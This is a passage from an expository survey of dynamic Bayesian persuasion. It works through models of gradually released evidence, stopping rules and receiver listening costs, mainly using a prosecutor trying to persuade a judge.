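The sender still concavifies, but the curve now includes her future payoff as well as today's. W appears on both sides of the equation, so one finds it by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until it converges.

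*Beeps* (Ely 2017) introduces this kind of problem. In its title example, a worker stops to check his email once he thinks a message is likely enough to be waiting. His employer sees the inbox, wants him to keep working, and can commit to a rule for when the worker's computer beeps. Suppose emails arrive at random, one an hour on average, and the worker stops when the probability of a waiting email passes 0.5.

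| Rule | Average time before he stops |
|---|---|
| Never beep | 42 minutes |
| Beep as soon as an email arrives | 60 minutes |
| Beep for a random 80% of emails | 70 minutes |
| Beep 42 minutes after the first email arrives | 102 minutes |

The figures follow from the formulas in Ely's online appendix. Under the delayed beep, a worker who has heard nothing knows that no email had arrived by 42 minutes ago. The probability that one has arrived since then is 0.5, so he is just willing to keep working. The employer gets those 42 minutes of work in addition to the average hour before the first email.

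No rule can do better than the delayed beep, because it reaches the static limit at every moment. For the first 42 minutes, the worker keeps working without being told anything. After that, at least half of the cases in which he is working must be cases with no email waiting. The probability that he is working is therefore at most twice the probability that no email has arrived, and the delayed beep reaches this maximum.

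Renault and colleagues call this kind of policy *greedy*. In each period, the sender gets the highest payoff she can for that period while revealing as little as possible. She stays silent whenever the receiver is already doing what she wants, because speaking could not raise today's payoff and she can still reveal tomorrow anything she might reveal today. They prove that with two states and two actions, the greedy policy is always optimal, however patient the sender is and however the state moves. It is therefore the best policy even when conditions alternate, although it falls short of 90% there.

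With three states, the sender sometimes does better by waiting. Their counterexample, with specific numbers, involves a project that is strong, mediocre or terrible. Investing for one period gains the investor 1 if the project is strong, loses him 1 if it is terrible, and loses him only 1/99 if it is mediocre. Each period, the project has an even chance of turning mediocre for good. At the start, he thinks it is strong with probability 2% and terrible with probability 98%.

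A greedy advisor pairs the 2% probability of "strong" with an equal amount of "terrible", so the investor invests 4% of the time. In the other 96% of cases he learns that the project is terrible, and she never earns anything from him again. If she says nothing for one period, his belief becomes 1% strong, 50% mediocre and 49% terrible. She can then get him to invest just over half the time by pairing half of the remaining "strong" with all of the "mediocre", because "mediocre" needs only 1 part "strong" to 99, while "terrible" needs an equal amount.

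Renault and colleagues call the starting belief and the long-run distribution in this example fairly extreme. They also study processes in which shocks arrive at random, each redrawing the state from a fixed distribution. If such a process starts from its long-run distribution, the greedy policy is optimal with any number of states. From any other start, some optimal policy eventually becomes greedy.

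When the sender's payoff changes smoothly with the receiver's belief, the future can also affect how far she shifts that belief. In Ely's example, a monopolist who cares only about the present would sometimes lower the buyer's belief to about 0.031. One who also cares about later sales lowers it only to about 0.058, and it then drifts down further without any message from her.

### Threatening to withhold future information

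These limits all assume that the receiver takes the best action given his current belief. A receiver who expects more information later may choose a different action if the sender can see what he does and stop informing him.

*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) gives an example in which one of three states is drawn at random each period, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The receiver gets 1 for choosing A in state 1, B in state 2 or C in state 3, and 0 otherwise. The sender gets 1 when the receiver chooses A, 1/2 when he chooses B and 0 when he chooses C, whatever the state.

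The sender's best one-period scheme recommends A in state 1 and B in state 2. In state 3, it recommends A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. The sender gets 0.7. The receiver gets 0.5, the same as if he ignored her and always chose C.

Over two periods with a patient receiver, the sender can do better than the static optimum. In the first period, she recommends A whatever the state. In the second, she recommends the right action in states 1 and 2, and in state 3 she recommends A 40% of the time and C otherwise. If the receiver doesn't choose A in the first period, she tells him nothing in the second.

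| | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Static optimum, per period | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Two-period scheme, period 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Two-period scheme, period 2 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Two-period scheme, average | 0.775 | 0.5 |

If he disobeys in the first period and chooses C, he gets 0.5 in that period but then only 0.5 in the second. Obeying also gives him 1 in total, so he is just willing to obey. The envelope argument fails here because he takes A at a belief where C is better for him.

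To do this, the sender must be able to commit to both the generous second period and the punishment, and the receiver must care enough about the future. With 20 periods and a receiver who values each period 0.7 times as much as the one before, Li and Lin compute an average payoff of about 0.728 for the sender, who alternates between exploiting him and making it up to him. If he values each period less than about half as much as the one before, she gains nothing over the static optimum.

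As the receiver becomes fully patient and the number of periods grows, the sender's average payoff approaches the best she could get if he only had to do as well overall as he would with no information. In this example, that payoff is 0.85. She recommends B in state 2 and A in the other two states. After hearing A, he would rather take C, but he takes A anyway because the recommendation of B is always right.

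The same threat would gain the prosecutor nothing. Suppose one patient judge hears a long series of cases, each with a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. He can be right 70% of the time by acquitting everyone, so he will follow her advice only if it makes him right at least that often. If he convicts x guilty and y innocent defendants in every hundred on her advice, he is right in x + 70 − y cases, so y cannot exceed x. Only thirty of the hundred are guilty, so she can get at most sixty convictions, the same 60% as in the static optimum. The judge has only two actions and the prosecutor always wants the same one, so she cannot make up for bad advice with good advice about other actions.

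### A receiver who does not follow Bayes' rule

The limits also rest on Bayes' rule, because they need the receiver's beliefs to average back to the prior. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, returns to the judge and prosecutor with a judge who updates by a rule due to David Grether:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the defendant is guilty, divided by its probability if he is innocent. Bayes' rule is the case α = β = 1. A judge with α below 1 gives too little weight to his prior belief, a bias known as *base-rate neglect*.

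When α = 1/2 and β = 1, the judge treats the prior odds of guilt, which are 3 to 7 (0.43), as if they were the square root of that, 0.65. The prosecutor can then flag every guilty defendant and 65% of the innocent ones, and the judge still convicts everyone flagged. The prosecutor therefore wins 76% of cases with a single test.

The prosecutor can win more cases with two tests, even if the first reveals nothing. The judge still takes the square root of his odds of guilt when he updates on the first test, which raises them from 0.43 to 0.65. He takes the square root again at the second test, so he starts from 0.81. She can then flag 81% of innocent defendants and win 87% of cases. Each additional uninformative test brings his odds closer to even, so with enough of them she wins almost every case.

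Splitting the evidence does not help her with every bias. If α = 1 and β = 2, the judge overreacts to new evidence and she again wins 76% with one test, but she cannot raise that by using more steps. Kobayashi shows that the effect of timing depends on whether the receiver's rule is *divisible*, meaning that he ends with the same belief whether he processes several results together or one at a time. Under mild conditions, timing makes no difference to the sender in any persuasion problem if the rule is divisible, and makes a difference in at least one problem if it is not. If a receiver moves only a fixed part of the way from his prior to the correct posterior, his rule is not divisible, and in some problems the sender does strictly better by persuading him in steps.

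Kobayashi finds it unnatural, in some settings, that repeated empty tests can make conviction nearly certain, and suggests limiting the number of steps or assuming a different updating rule. The calculation requires the judge to grow more suspicious each time he learns nothing.

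## Producing the optimal beliefs from evidence that arrives gradually

So far the prosecutor has chosen how far each piece of evidence moves the judge's belief, even when she spread her evidence over many months. A real investigator has less control, because laboratories take weeks to test a sample and witnesses come forward when they are ready. Suppose for now that the judge always stays until the prosecutor rests her case. How much slow evidence hurts her then depends on the kind of evidence she is waiting for.

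### Evidence that arrives as sudden news

In the model of Che and colleagues, the prosecutor looks for a particular kind of news, which arrives at random. Write p for the judge's current belief that the defendant is guilty. If she puts all her effort into finding news that would move his belief from p to q, it arrives at the rate

λ × p(1 − p) ÷ |q − p|

where λ measures how productive her investigation is. Random arrivals of this sort form a *Poisson process*. At a belief of 0.3, news that would raise it to 0.5 arrives at rate 1.05λ, proof of innocence at 0.7λ and proof of guilt at 0.3λ. The more a piece of news would change the judge's mind, the longer she has to wait for it.

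Weak news is more frequent because it includes false alarms. Proof of guilt arrives at rate λ if the defendant is guilty and never if he is innocent. If the prosecutor lowers her standards, she adds false alarms at the same rate whether he is guilty or innocent. If that rate is 0.75λ, incriminating news arrives at rate 1.75λ for a guilty defendant and 0.75λ for an innocent one. This 7 to 3 ratio exactly offsets the prior odds of guilt, 3 to 7, and raises the judge's belief in guilt to 0.5.

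The judge also learns when no evidence arrives. If the prosecutor is looking for evidence of innocence and finds none, the judge's belief in guilt drifts up at speed λp(1 − p). If she is looking for evidence of guilt and finds none, his belief drifts down at the same speed. The drift cancels the jumps on average, so Bayes plausibility holds at every instant. The speed does not depend on q because the arrival rate times the size of the jump is always λp(1 − p).

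Suppose now that she looks only for conclusive proof of innocence, such as a watertight alibi, and stops once the judge's belief reaches 0.5. This seems a strange thing for a prosecutor to do, but the optimal test in the one-shot trial also clears only innocent people. If an alibi turns up, the belief falls to 0 and the judge acquits. An innocent defendant goes without one for a time t with probability e^(−λt), and a guilty defendant never has one, so the odds of guilt grow at rate λ while the search continues. They have to rise from 3/7 to 1, which takes

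log(7/3) ÷ λ ≈ 0.85 ÷ λ

where log is the natural logarithm. At that moment e^(−λt) equals 3/7, so 3/7 of innocent defendants still have no alibi. The judge convicts them along with all the guilty. This is exactly the optimal test, and it wins her the full 60%.

The search lasts the full 0.85/λ for every guilty defendant and 0.57/λ on average for an innocent one, so the overall average is about 0.65/λ. If an innocent defendant's alibi takes a month to find on average, the investigation lasts at most 26 days and about 20 on average, and every conviction comes on the last possible day. Che and colleagues note that other Poisson searches can produce the same two beliefs in the same proportions.

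### Evidence that accumulates in small pieces

Other evidence comes as a stream of small, unreliable items, such as phone records or bank transfers. The standard model adds them up into a running score. The score rises faster on average if the defendant is guilty, but it also moves up and down at random, following a *Brownian motion*. Let κ be the difference between the two average speeds divided by the size of the noise. After a time of 1/κ², the gap between the average scores of guilty and innocent defendants is as large as one standard deviation of the noise. The judge's belief then changes by

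dp = κ p(1 − p) dB

where dB is a random step with mean zero and variance dt. His belief moves without jumps, fastest near 0.5 and ever more slowly near 0 or 1. It never gets to 0, because no finite amount of noisy evidence is conclusive.

Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem*, study this process, which they name after Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on when to stop sampling. They show that with two states, every distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior has a stopping rule that produces it. If the distribution includes certainty, however, the sampling has a positive probability of never stopping. For example, a prosecutor who rests her case only when the belief reaches 0.5 gets to that point 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the belief approaches 0 and the trial never ends.

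So she needs a low belief at which to give up. A formula from Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, gives the least time, on average, in which she can produce any given distribution of final beliefs:

(2 ÷ κ²) × (E[Ψ(final belief)] − Ψ(prior)), where Ψ(p) = (2p − 1) × log(p ÷ (1 − p))

Ψ is 0 at a belief of 0.5 and grows without limit as the belief approaches 0 or 1. The formula works because Ψ(p) rises at an average rate of κ²/2 while all the evidence is coming in, whatever the current belief. Dividing the total rise by this rate gives the expected time.

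Suppose she gives up when the belief falls to 0.01. The belief reaches 0.5 with probability 0.29 ÷ 0.49, or 59.2%. Ψ is 4.50 at 0.01 and 0.34 at the prior, so its average rise is 0.408 × 4.50 − 0.34, or 1.50, and the expected time is about 3.0/κ².

| Belief at which she gives up | Convictions | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 1.1/κ² |
| 0.01 | 59.2% | 3.0/κ² |
| 0.001 | 59.92% | 4.8/κ² |
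| 0.0001 | 59.99% | 6.7/κ² |

In each row, she gets roughly ten times closer to 60% than in the row before, and the average trial is a little under 2/κ² longer. She can get as close to 60% as she likes, but she can't reach it with a trial of finite average length. A fixed deadline also keeps her below 60%. If she stops when the belief reaches 0.5 or at time 10/κ², whichever comes first, she wins 58.8% of cases.

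### How long the prosecutor should go on

Morris and Strack prove that the expected time depends only on the distribution of final beliefs. Every stopping rule that ends at 0.01 and 0.5 in the right proportions takes the same time on average, so the prosecutor can express the loss from sampling as a function of the final belief. She subtracts this function from her indirect payoff and takes the concave envelope of the difference, just as she would take the envelope of the payoff itself if sampling involved no loss.

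For the trial, suppose each unit of time costs her c, measured in convictions. The envelope then gives a simple rule for the belief b at which to give up:

c = κ² × b(1 − b) ÷ (1 − 2b)²

If an investigation of length 1/κ² costs the prosecutor 1% of the value of a conviction, she gives up when the probability of guilt falls to about 0.01. If it costs 14%, she gives up at 0.1 and wins only half her cases. If it costs more than about 1.3 times the value of a conviction, she should not start.

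This rule does not depend on the prior. A prosecutor who plans at the outset to give up at 0.01 will therefore still want to do so when the belief has fallen to 0.05, and will still want to rest her case at 0.5. Morris and Strack make the same point about any sender who decides when sampling stops. Her best plan remains best at every later moment, so she gains nothing by committing to her future behaviour. If the judge cannot leave, slowness alone does not make commitment to future experiments valuable.

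Certainty has an infinite cost when every day of sampling costs the same. Morris and Strack also consider a daily cost proportional to p(1 − p), so further evidence costs less as the answer becomes clearer. This corresponds to the *entropy cost* that many economists use to model limited attention. The prosecutor could then approach 60% at a finite total cost, about 1.9/κ² times the initial daily cost, even though some trials would still never end. Morris and Strack find this plausible for mental effort but less natural for gathering physical evidence, so it may describe a judge reading a file better than a prosecutor compiling one.

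### Whether it helps to blur the evidence

In the one-shot trial, the prosecutor gains by using a less accurate test than she could. Urgun and Whitmeyer prove that, under certain conditions, she cannot gain by blurring evidence that arrives gradually, whether by releasing only summaries or by holding some records back for a while. In their model, the sender commits to a rule for what the public sees and when the evidence stops, and each extra day of delay hurts her at least as much as the one before. She does best to show everything as it comes in and to influence the verdict only by choosing when to stop.

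The proof uses the fact that blurring the evidence slows the receiver's learning. His belief moves as it would if he saw everything, but more slowly, so the sender could produce the same final beliefs sooner by showing everything. In the trial, she wants only two final beliefs, and the only sensible way to produce them is to stop when his belief first reaches either one, so showing everything until then is optimal.

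When there are more than two final beliefs, several stopping rules have the same average duration, but some vary more in duration than others. Variability is a disadvantage when the harm from delay accelerates, because a two-year trial is then more than twice as bad as a one-year trial. Urgun and Whitmeyer use David Root's 1969 rule, which sets a date for each belief in advance and stops the first time the belief takes a value on or after that value's date. Of all the rules that lead to the same final beliefs, this one has the least variable duration, and it requires no blurring.

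The theorem requires that the sender know nothing about the state beyond the evidence so far and be unable to see future evidence in advance. It also requires that the receiver's belief never move further by any date than full disclosure could have moved it by then. The sender may still stay silent for a while and catch up later.

Urgun and Whitmeyer show what goes wrong without this last condition. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and the evidence gathered by date 1 points to the true state two-thirds of the time. The receiver acts once his belief in the state the sender favours reaches a threshold just under 2/3. Delay does no harm until shortly after date 1 but is ruinous from then on. If the sender shows all the evidence as it arrives, the receiver's belief reaches the threshold by date 1 in about 43% of cases. If she instead says nothing until date 1, and then quickly reveals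 only which way the evidence points, she persuades him half the time. Her summary combines cases where the evidence barely favours her with cases where it strongly favours her, and the average belief is just high enough for him to act.

Urgun and Whitmeyer regard such rapid release as pathological, but an expert who studies a case for a year and then gives the court a one-line opinion does something very similar. Their theorem seems to apply better to evidence that emerges in open court than to evidence that a party first studies in private.

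The assumption about delay costs also matters because it leaves out a sender who discounts the future. Discounting makes variable durations attractive, since finishing a month early gains more than finishing a month late loses. Zhong (2017), in *Time preference and information acquisition*, compares three ways for a decision-maker to learn which of two equally likely states is true. All three use the same limited capacity for information and take one unit of time on average. A payoff of 1 on learning the truth, discounted at rate 1, is worth 0.37 if it comes at a fixed date, 0.46 with Brownian evidence, and 0.50 if the whole truth arrives in a single piece of Poisson news. The Poisson method has the most variable timing of any method that wastes no capacity.

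Impatience can also make full disclosure better than blurring. In *Persuading while Learning* (2024), by Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, a sender learns privately about a product while trying to persuade someone to adopt it. If her belief follows a random walk and she is impatient enough, her best policy is to reveal everything she knows until he adopts.

Urgun and Whitmeyer extend their result to a receiver who may act whenever he likes and whose payoff falls the longer he waits. This requires a stricter condition, which also rules out catching up after a silence. Starting from any reporting policy and the receiver's best response to it, they construct a version with full disclosure that ends in the same distribution of beliefs. The receiver is still willing to listen to the end, and neither side waits longer on average. A sender can use this construction to deliver a given amount of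 information to an impatient receiver. It does not make him willing to sit through the optimal test of the one-shot trial, which leaves him no better off than deciding without it. Urgun and Whitmeyer also assume in the extension that the sender commits to her whole policy in advance.

### A receiver who acts at every moment

Some receivers act repeatedly as evidence arrives, rather than deciding once at the end. Investors can change their stake in a firm every month while its managers produce evidence about a project, and governments can adjust a policy as the research comes in. *Slow persuasion* (Escudé and Sinander, 2023) studies such a receiver, who at each moment takes the best action given his current belief. The sender gets a payoff from that action while it lasts, and discounts future payoffs at rate r. Brownian evidence is free to her, and she chooses how fast to release it, up to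 a maximum speed.

Let v(p) now be her payoff per unit of time when the belief is p, and W(p) the discounted average of all her payoffs from then on. If she releases evidence at full speed,

W(p) = v(p) + (κ² ÷ 2r) × p²(1 − p)² × W″(p)

Here κ is the signal-to-noise ratio at the maximum speed, and W″ is the second derivative of W, which is positive where the graph curves upwards. The last term is the value of keeping the belief moving. Where W is a straight line, the sender's gains and losses from a small change in the belief cancel out on average, so moving the belief a little helps her only where W curves upwards. She stops when this term would be negative, and W then equals v.

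A sender with instant evidence would get the concave envelope, which is a straight line between the two beliefs she aims for. If evidence arrives slowly, her W is strictly convex wherever the envelope is straight and above v, because there she gives up something today for a better payoff later. W lies below the envelope there because she has to wait for the beliefs she wants, and until they arrive the receiver acts on his intermediate beliefs.

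To see the size of the loss, suppose the judge decides every day whether to hold the defendant in custody, and does so when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 per unit of time while the defendant is held. She releases evidence until the belief reaches 0.5 and then stops, since she cannot do better than 1. Solving the equation gives

W(0.3) = 0.6 × (3/7)^(ξ − 1), where ξ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r ÷ κ²)

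If r is 0.01κ², a delay of 1/κ² reduces the value of a payoff by about 1%, and she gets 0.59. If r is 0.1κ² she gets 0.52, and if r equals κ² she gets only 0.26. In that last case W(p) is 2p² ÷ (1 − p) up to 0.5, which is well below the straight line 2p over most of that range. She never stops searching at low beliefs, because evidence is free and she loses nothing by continuing, even when the case is hopeless.

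Impatience lowers this prosecutor's payoff without changing the beliefs she aims for. Escudé and Sinander point out that this is special to a sender who always wants the same one of two actions. In their main example, the sender's preferred action depends on the state. A risky action gives each side 3 if the state is good and 0 if it is bad, but costs the sender 1 and the receiver 2. A safe action gives each side 0. The receiver takes the risk when his belief in the good state is at least 2/3. At that belief, the sender's expected payoff jumps from 0 to 1, then rises linearly to 2 when the receiver is certain the state is good.

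With instant evidence, the sender would reveal everything, because the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 2 and its height at 2/3 is 4/3. With slow evidence, she can stop once the belief reaches 2/3 and keep a payoff of 1 forever. If she continues, the belief may rise towards 1 and double her payoff, but it is just as likely to fall at once, and the receiver then abandons the risky action.

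Escudé and Sinander's *Supplement to “Slow persuasion”* (2023) gives the solution in closed form. With the payoffs above, continuing at a belief of 2/3 is worth (ξ + 1/3) ÷ (2ξ − 1), which is more than 1 only if ξ is below 4/3. The sender therefore continues if r is less than 2/9 of κ², and stops otherwise. When r is 0.1κ², continuing is worth 1.12, and when r is 0.01κ², it is worth 1.30, close to the 4/3 she would get with instant evidence.

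The sender's patience matters more to the receiver than to the sender. A patient sender keeps releasing evidence, and the receiver learns the truth in the long run. An impatient sender leaves him either almost certain that the state is bad or exactly indifferent, with a belief of 2/3. His payoff is 0 in both cases, so her evidence is worth nothing to him if his belief started below 2/3.

Escudé and Sinander prove general versions of these findings. The slower the evidence, the less of it the sender releases in total, whatever the two sides' preferences. As the maximum speed increases, W rises towards the concave envelope at every belief, and the long-run beliefs approach those she would choose with instant evidence. Greater patience has the same effect, because only the ratio of κ² to r matters. But however slow the evidence becomes, a sender who starts below 2/3 keeps releasing it until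 the belief reaches 2/3 or approaches 0, so the total amount does not shrink to zero.

Slow evidence can create a conflict even between people who want the same thing. Suppose the receiver shares the sender's payoffs in this example, but she starts with a belief of 1/2 in the good state and he starts with 1/5. With instant evidence, she would reveal everything and they would then agree. With slow evidence, he takes the risky action once his belief reaches 1/3, when hers is 2/3. Her problem is the same as before, so if she is impatient she stops there and neither learns the truth. Contracts that give everyone the same goals would not prevent this, because the two sides disagree only about the facts.

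In Escudé and Sinander's model, the sender cannot commit to future evidence, and in the equilibria they study, she would gain nothing from being able to. The receiver acts on his current belief regardless of what she plans to do later, so a promise would not change his behaviour. Escudé and Sinander contrast this with models in which the receiver chooses when to take a single action that ends the interaction. In those models, the sender strictly benefits from commitment.

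## A receiver who pays to listen and can leave

Now suppose the judge can end the trial on any day by giving his verdict. Listening costs him c per unit of time, where a correct verdict is worth 1. The prosecutor can still commit to all her future actions. Che and colleagues also include a cost for the prosecutor's time, but we can leave it out here because it doesn't affect whether the judge stays.

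Suppose time is measured in months and λ = 1, so an innocent defendant's alibi takes a month to find on average. If c = 0.035, the judge would spend a month listening only if it raised his chance of a correct verdict by at least 3.5 percentage points.

### Why the judge acquits on the first day

If the judge listened until the end, the alibi search that stops at a belief of 0.5 would win the prosecutor 60% of cases. The search lasts 0.65 months on average, which costs the judge about 0.023, and the evidence does not raise his expected payoff from the verdict. He therefore does better to acquit everyone on the first day, and the prosecutor wins no cases. Lowering the cost of listening to 0.0001 a month would not change this, because any positive cost exceeds the value of the evidence to the judge.

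She can't solve this by rearranging the evidence. Let G be the share of all cases in which the judge convicts a guilty defendant, and I the share in which he convicts an innocent one. He is right with probability G + 0.7 − I, so his rent is G − I. The conviction rate is

G + I = 2G − (G − I) ≤ 0.6 − rent

because G is at most 0.3. The judge stays only if his rent covers what he expects to pay for listening. It follows that

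conviction rate ≤ 0.6 − expected listening cost

This argument doesn't depend on how the evidence arrives, so it applies to alibis, phone records and any mixture of them. The conviction rate stays below 60% as long as evidence takes time and the judge would rather spend less time listening.

Che and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Henry and Ottaviani's 2019 model of drug approval. In one version, a company stops its trials as soon as the regulator is just willing to approve the drug, and the regulator has to wait for the company to apply. If the regulator could decide at any time and lost something by waiting, it would decide immediately, so the company could not persuade it with trials.

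The impossibility result depends on the receiver getting no rent, so it does not extend to cases like Forges's four-action example. Che and colleagues find that when a third action leaves the receiver with a rent, the sender can reach the static optimum if and only if the listening cost is low enough.

The judge's dislike of waiting does not hurt the prosecutor if the evidence is instant. In the model of Koh and colleagues, the sender faces no limit on the speed of evidence, and the receiver has the judge's payoffs, except that each moment of delay lowers them. A prosecutor who cared only about the verdict would run the 3/7 test immediately. The optimal plan in the model approaches this one as the sender comes to care far more about the verdict than about its timing.

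The effort of listening can cause the same problem even without any delay. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) studies a receiver who must make an effort to absorb the sender's signal. If the signal can only leave him indifferent or confirm the safe choice, it is worth nothing to him and he ignores it. The sender therefore reveals more as listening takes more effort, at least while the effort is small. If reading the prosecutor's report reduced the judge's utility by 0.03, the prosecutor would have to raise his belief after a flag to 0.526, and would win 57% of cases. If it reduced his utility by more than 0.3, which is the value of full disclosure, he would not read any report.

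### A plan that pays the judge for his time

To keep the judge listening, the prosecutor must promise him more evidence than she would like to give. Che and colleagues consider a simple strategy in which she searches for conclusive proof of innocence, as before, but continues until his belief reaches a target p\* above 0.5.

Suppose his current belief is p. Bayes plausibility means that the belief reaches p\* with probability p/p\*, and an alibi turns up first with probability 1 − p/p\*. After an alibi he acquits and is certainly right. At the target he convicts and is right with probability p\*. Before subtracting the cost of listening, his expected payoff is

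(1 − p/p\*) × 1 + (p/p\*) × p\* = 1 − p/p\* + p

Acquitting at once would give him 1 − p, so his rent is

p(2 − 1/p\*)

The receiver's rent is zero when the target is 0.5 and rises with the target. With a prior of 0.3 and a target of 0.6, his rent is 0.1.

His listening cost depends on how long the search lasts. Without an alibi, the belief takes a time T to reach the target, where

T = (1/λ) × log[(p\*/(1 − p\*)) × ((1 − p)/p)]

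As before, the search lasts the full time T if the defendant is guilty. If he is innocent, it lasts (1 − e^(−λT))/λ on average. The probability that he is innocent and the search finds his alibi is (1 − p)(1 − e^(−λT)), which equals 1 − p/p\*. Averaging over the two states, the judge expects to pay

(c/λ) × (p × log[(p\*/(1 − p\*)) × ((1 − p)/p)] + 1 − p/p\*)

Only the ratio of c to λ matters, so halving the cost of the judge's time has the same effect as doubling the speed of the investigation.

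The prosecutor wants the lowest target at which the rent covers this cost. With a prior of 0.3 and c/λ = 0.035, that target is just above 0.521. The rent and the cost are then both about 0.025, and she wins about 57.5% of cases (0.3 ÷ 0.521).

The prosecutor loses 2.5 percentage points of convictions, exactly the judge's listening cost. The plan convicts every guilty defendant, so G is 0.3 and the earlier inequality becomes an equality, which means each percentage point of rent for the judge reduces convictions by one percentage point. The rent comes from acquitting some innocent defendants whom the static optimum would have convicted.

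| Listening cost per month | Lowest target | Convictions | Average length of trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.581 | 51.6% | 0.84 months |
| 0.035 | 0.521 | 57.5% | 0.70 months |
| 0.01 | 0.506 | 59.3% | 0.67 months |
| 0.001 | 0.5005 | 59.93% | 0.66 months |

As the listening cost falls, the target falls towards 0.5 and the conviction rate rises towards 60%. This is because the judge needs less compensation for each day of the trial, even though the trial barely gets shorter. A committed prosecutor can come as close to the static optimum as she likes if the cost is low enough, but she can't reach it at any positive cost.

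A judge who starts out more doubtful of guilt needs a more informative plan. With a prior of 0.1 and a listening cost of 0.035 a month, the lowest target belief that keeps him listening is about 0.62, and the prosecutor wins 16.1% of cases instead of the static optimum of 20%. This is because the search takes longer on average, and there are fewer guilty defendants whose conviction would make listening worthwhile for the judge.

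### Whether he stays until the target

So far we have checked only that the judge is willing to start listening. He can leave on any later day, so the remaining evidence has to be worth its cost at every belief he passes through. Koh and colleagues require that, at each date, a receiver who is still listening expects at least as much from continuing as from deciding on his current information. In the alibi search, the judge is still listening only if no alibi has turned up, so there is just one belief to check at each date.

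The table shows the plan with a cost of 0.035 a month and a target of 0.521. The gain is relative to the best verdict the receiver could give at that moment, which is acquittal below 0.5 and conviction above it.

| Current belief | Gain from the remaining evidence | Cost of hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 0.033 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| 0.51 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

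The receiver is least willing to stay on the first day. After that, the costs he has already paid no longer affect his decision, and the useful part of the evidence gets closer.

One might expect him to lose patience once his belief passes 0.5, since he is then ready to convict. But this is when listening is most useful to him. An alibi that turns up while his belief is below 0.5 only confirms the acquittal he would have given anyway. Above 0.5, it saves him from convicting an innocent person, which is worth 1 to him. Alibis arrive at rate λ(1 − p), so each further moment of listening pays for itself as long as

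c ≤ λ(1 − p)

This condition is hardest to satisfy at the target, where 1 − p is smallest. At a target of 0.521, the right-hand side is 0.479 a month, almost fourteen times the receiver's cost. Che and colleagues prove the general version by showing that the receiver's payoff from staying is a convex function of his belief and that, at the target, it equals his payoff from acting and has a slope no steeper.

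The plan therefore gives the judge nothing of value until its last few days. His belief takes almost 26 days to rise from 0.3 to 0.5, then less than three more to reach 0.521. Out of a hundred defendants, his belief reaches 0.5 for sixty, and an alibi clears about 2.5 of those sixty in the last days. These acquittals are all the judge gains from a trial of up to four weeks. The prosecutor would have won convictions in those cases by stopping at 0.5, so she will continue only if she is bound to or has some other reason to.

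### A steady stream of evidence

It is harder to keep the judge listening when the evidence is a noisy stream of phone records or bank transfers. During the alibi search, his belief either rises or falls straight to 0, so he never has to decide whether a weak case is still worth hearing. With a noisy (Brownian) stream, his belief can drift down to 0.1 or 0.05, where more records are unlikely to change his verdict and he may prefer to leave.

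Urgun and Whitmeyer's case for full disclosure extends to a receiver who can leave, but they do not work out which plan is best for the sender.

One simple plan is to show the judge everything and stop when his belief reaches a fixed target b. He then walks out at the belief a where further listening is no longer worth its cost. The formula for the expected time of a Brownian investigation gives the condition

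(2c/κ²) × [Ψ(b) − Ψ(a) − Ψ′(a)(b − a)] = 2b − 1

Ψ is the function from that formula, Ψ′ is its slope, and 2b − 1 is what the judge gains by convicting instead of acquitting at the target. A higher target increases this gain and makes him stay longer when the case goes badly, but it makes conviction harder to reach. With a prior of 0.3, the best fixed targets are roughly as follows.

| Cost of listening for a time 1/κ² | Target | He walks out at | Convictions |
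|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 55.6% |
| 0.0001 | 0.505 | 0.01 | 58.6% |

The conviction rate again approaches 60% as the cost falls, though more slowly than the alibi search might suggest. The prosecutor has to compensate the judge, and now also fails to convict some guilty defendants because the judge leaves when the early records happen to suggest innocence.

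### The best committed plan

The alibi search proves that a committed sender can approach the static optimum, but it does not rule out a better plan. Che and colleagues call the best dynamic plan for a fully committed sender "nontrivial to characterize" and do not try to characterize it.

No plan can achieve a conviction rate above 60% minus the judge's expected listening cost, and the alibi search achieves exactly that rate when it uses the lowest target. At a cost of 0.035, a plan that won more than 57.5% would therefore have to finish sooner, in less than 0.70 months on average.

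When listening is burdensome, it is easy to find a better plan. If c/λ is above about 0.174, no target makes the alibi search worthwhile for a judge with a prior of 0.3. A higher target increases the judge's rent but lengthens the search, and beyond a target of about 0.82 the added time outweighs the added rent.

Suppose c/λ is 0.2, and the prosecutor instead promises to look for conclusive proof of guilt. Such proof arrives at rate λp and prevents a wrong acquittal, so the judge is willing to listen as long as p is at least 0.2. His belief drifts down from 0.3 while nothing turns up, and he acquits when it reaches 0.2. Proof of guilt arrives before then with probability 0.1 ÷ 0.8, so the prosecutor wins 12.5% of cases, while the alibi search would have won none. The judge listens because this search could change his verdict on any day, whereas he wouldn't sit through weeks of evidence that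 becomes useful only at the end.

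## Which evidence the sender looks for, and how long persuasion takes

A prosecutor who cannot promise future evidence can still win convictions if the judge expects her to continue until his belief in guilt reaches a target above 0.5. He then waits for that target even if she pauses, so stopping early would gain her nothing. In the simplest equilibria of this kind, the judge acquits when his belief is below some low level, convicts when it reaches the target, and listens in between. While he listens, the prosecutor chooses at each moment what evidence to look for, which determines how long the trial lasts and sometimes how often she wins.

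As before, time is in months, λ = 1, and each month of listening reduces the judge's payoff by 0.035. Each month of searching now also reduces the prosecutor's payoff by 0.035, unless stated otherwise, and a conviction adds 1 to her payoff.

### Three ways to search

Let V(p) be the prosecutor's expected payoff at belief p, after her costs. If she looks for news that would raise the belief from p to q, she gains, per month and before costs,

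λp(1 − p) × [(V(q) − V(p)) ÷ (q − p) − V′(p)]

The fraction is the slope of the line from her current point on the graph of V to the point she is aiming for. V′(p) is the slope of the graph at p, and it appears in the formula because the belief drifts down while no news arrives. For news that would lower the belief, the two slopes swap places.

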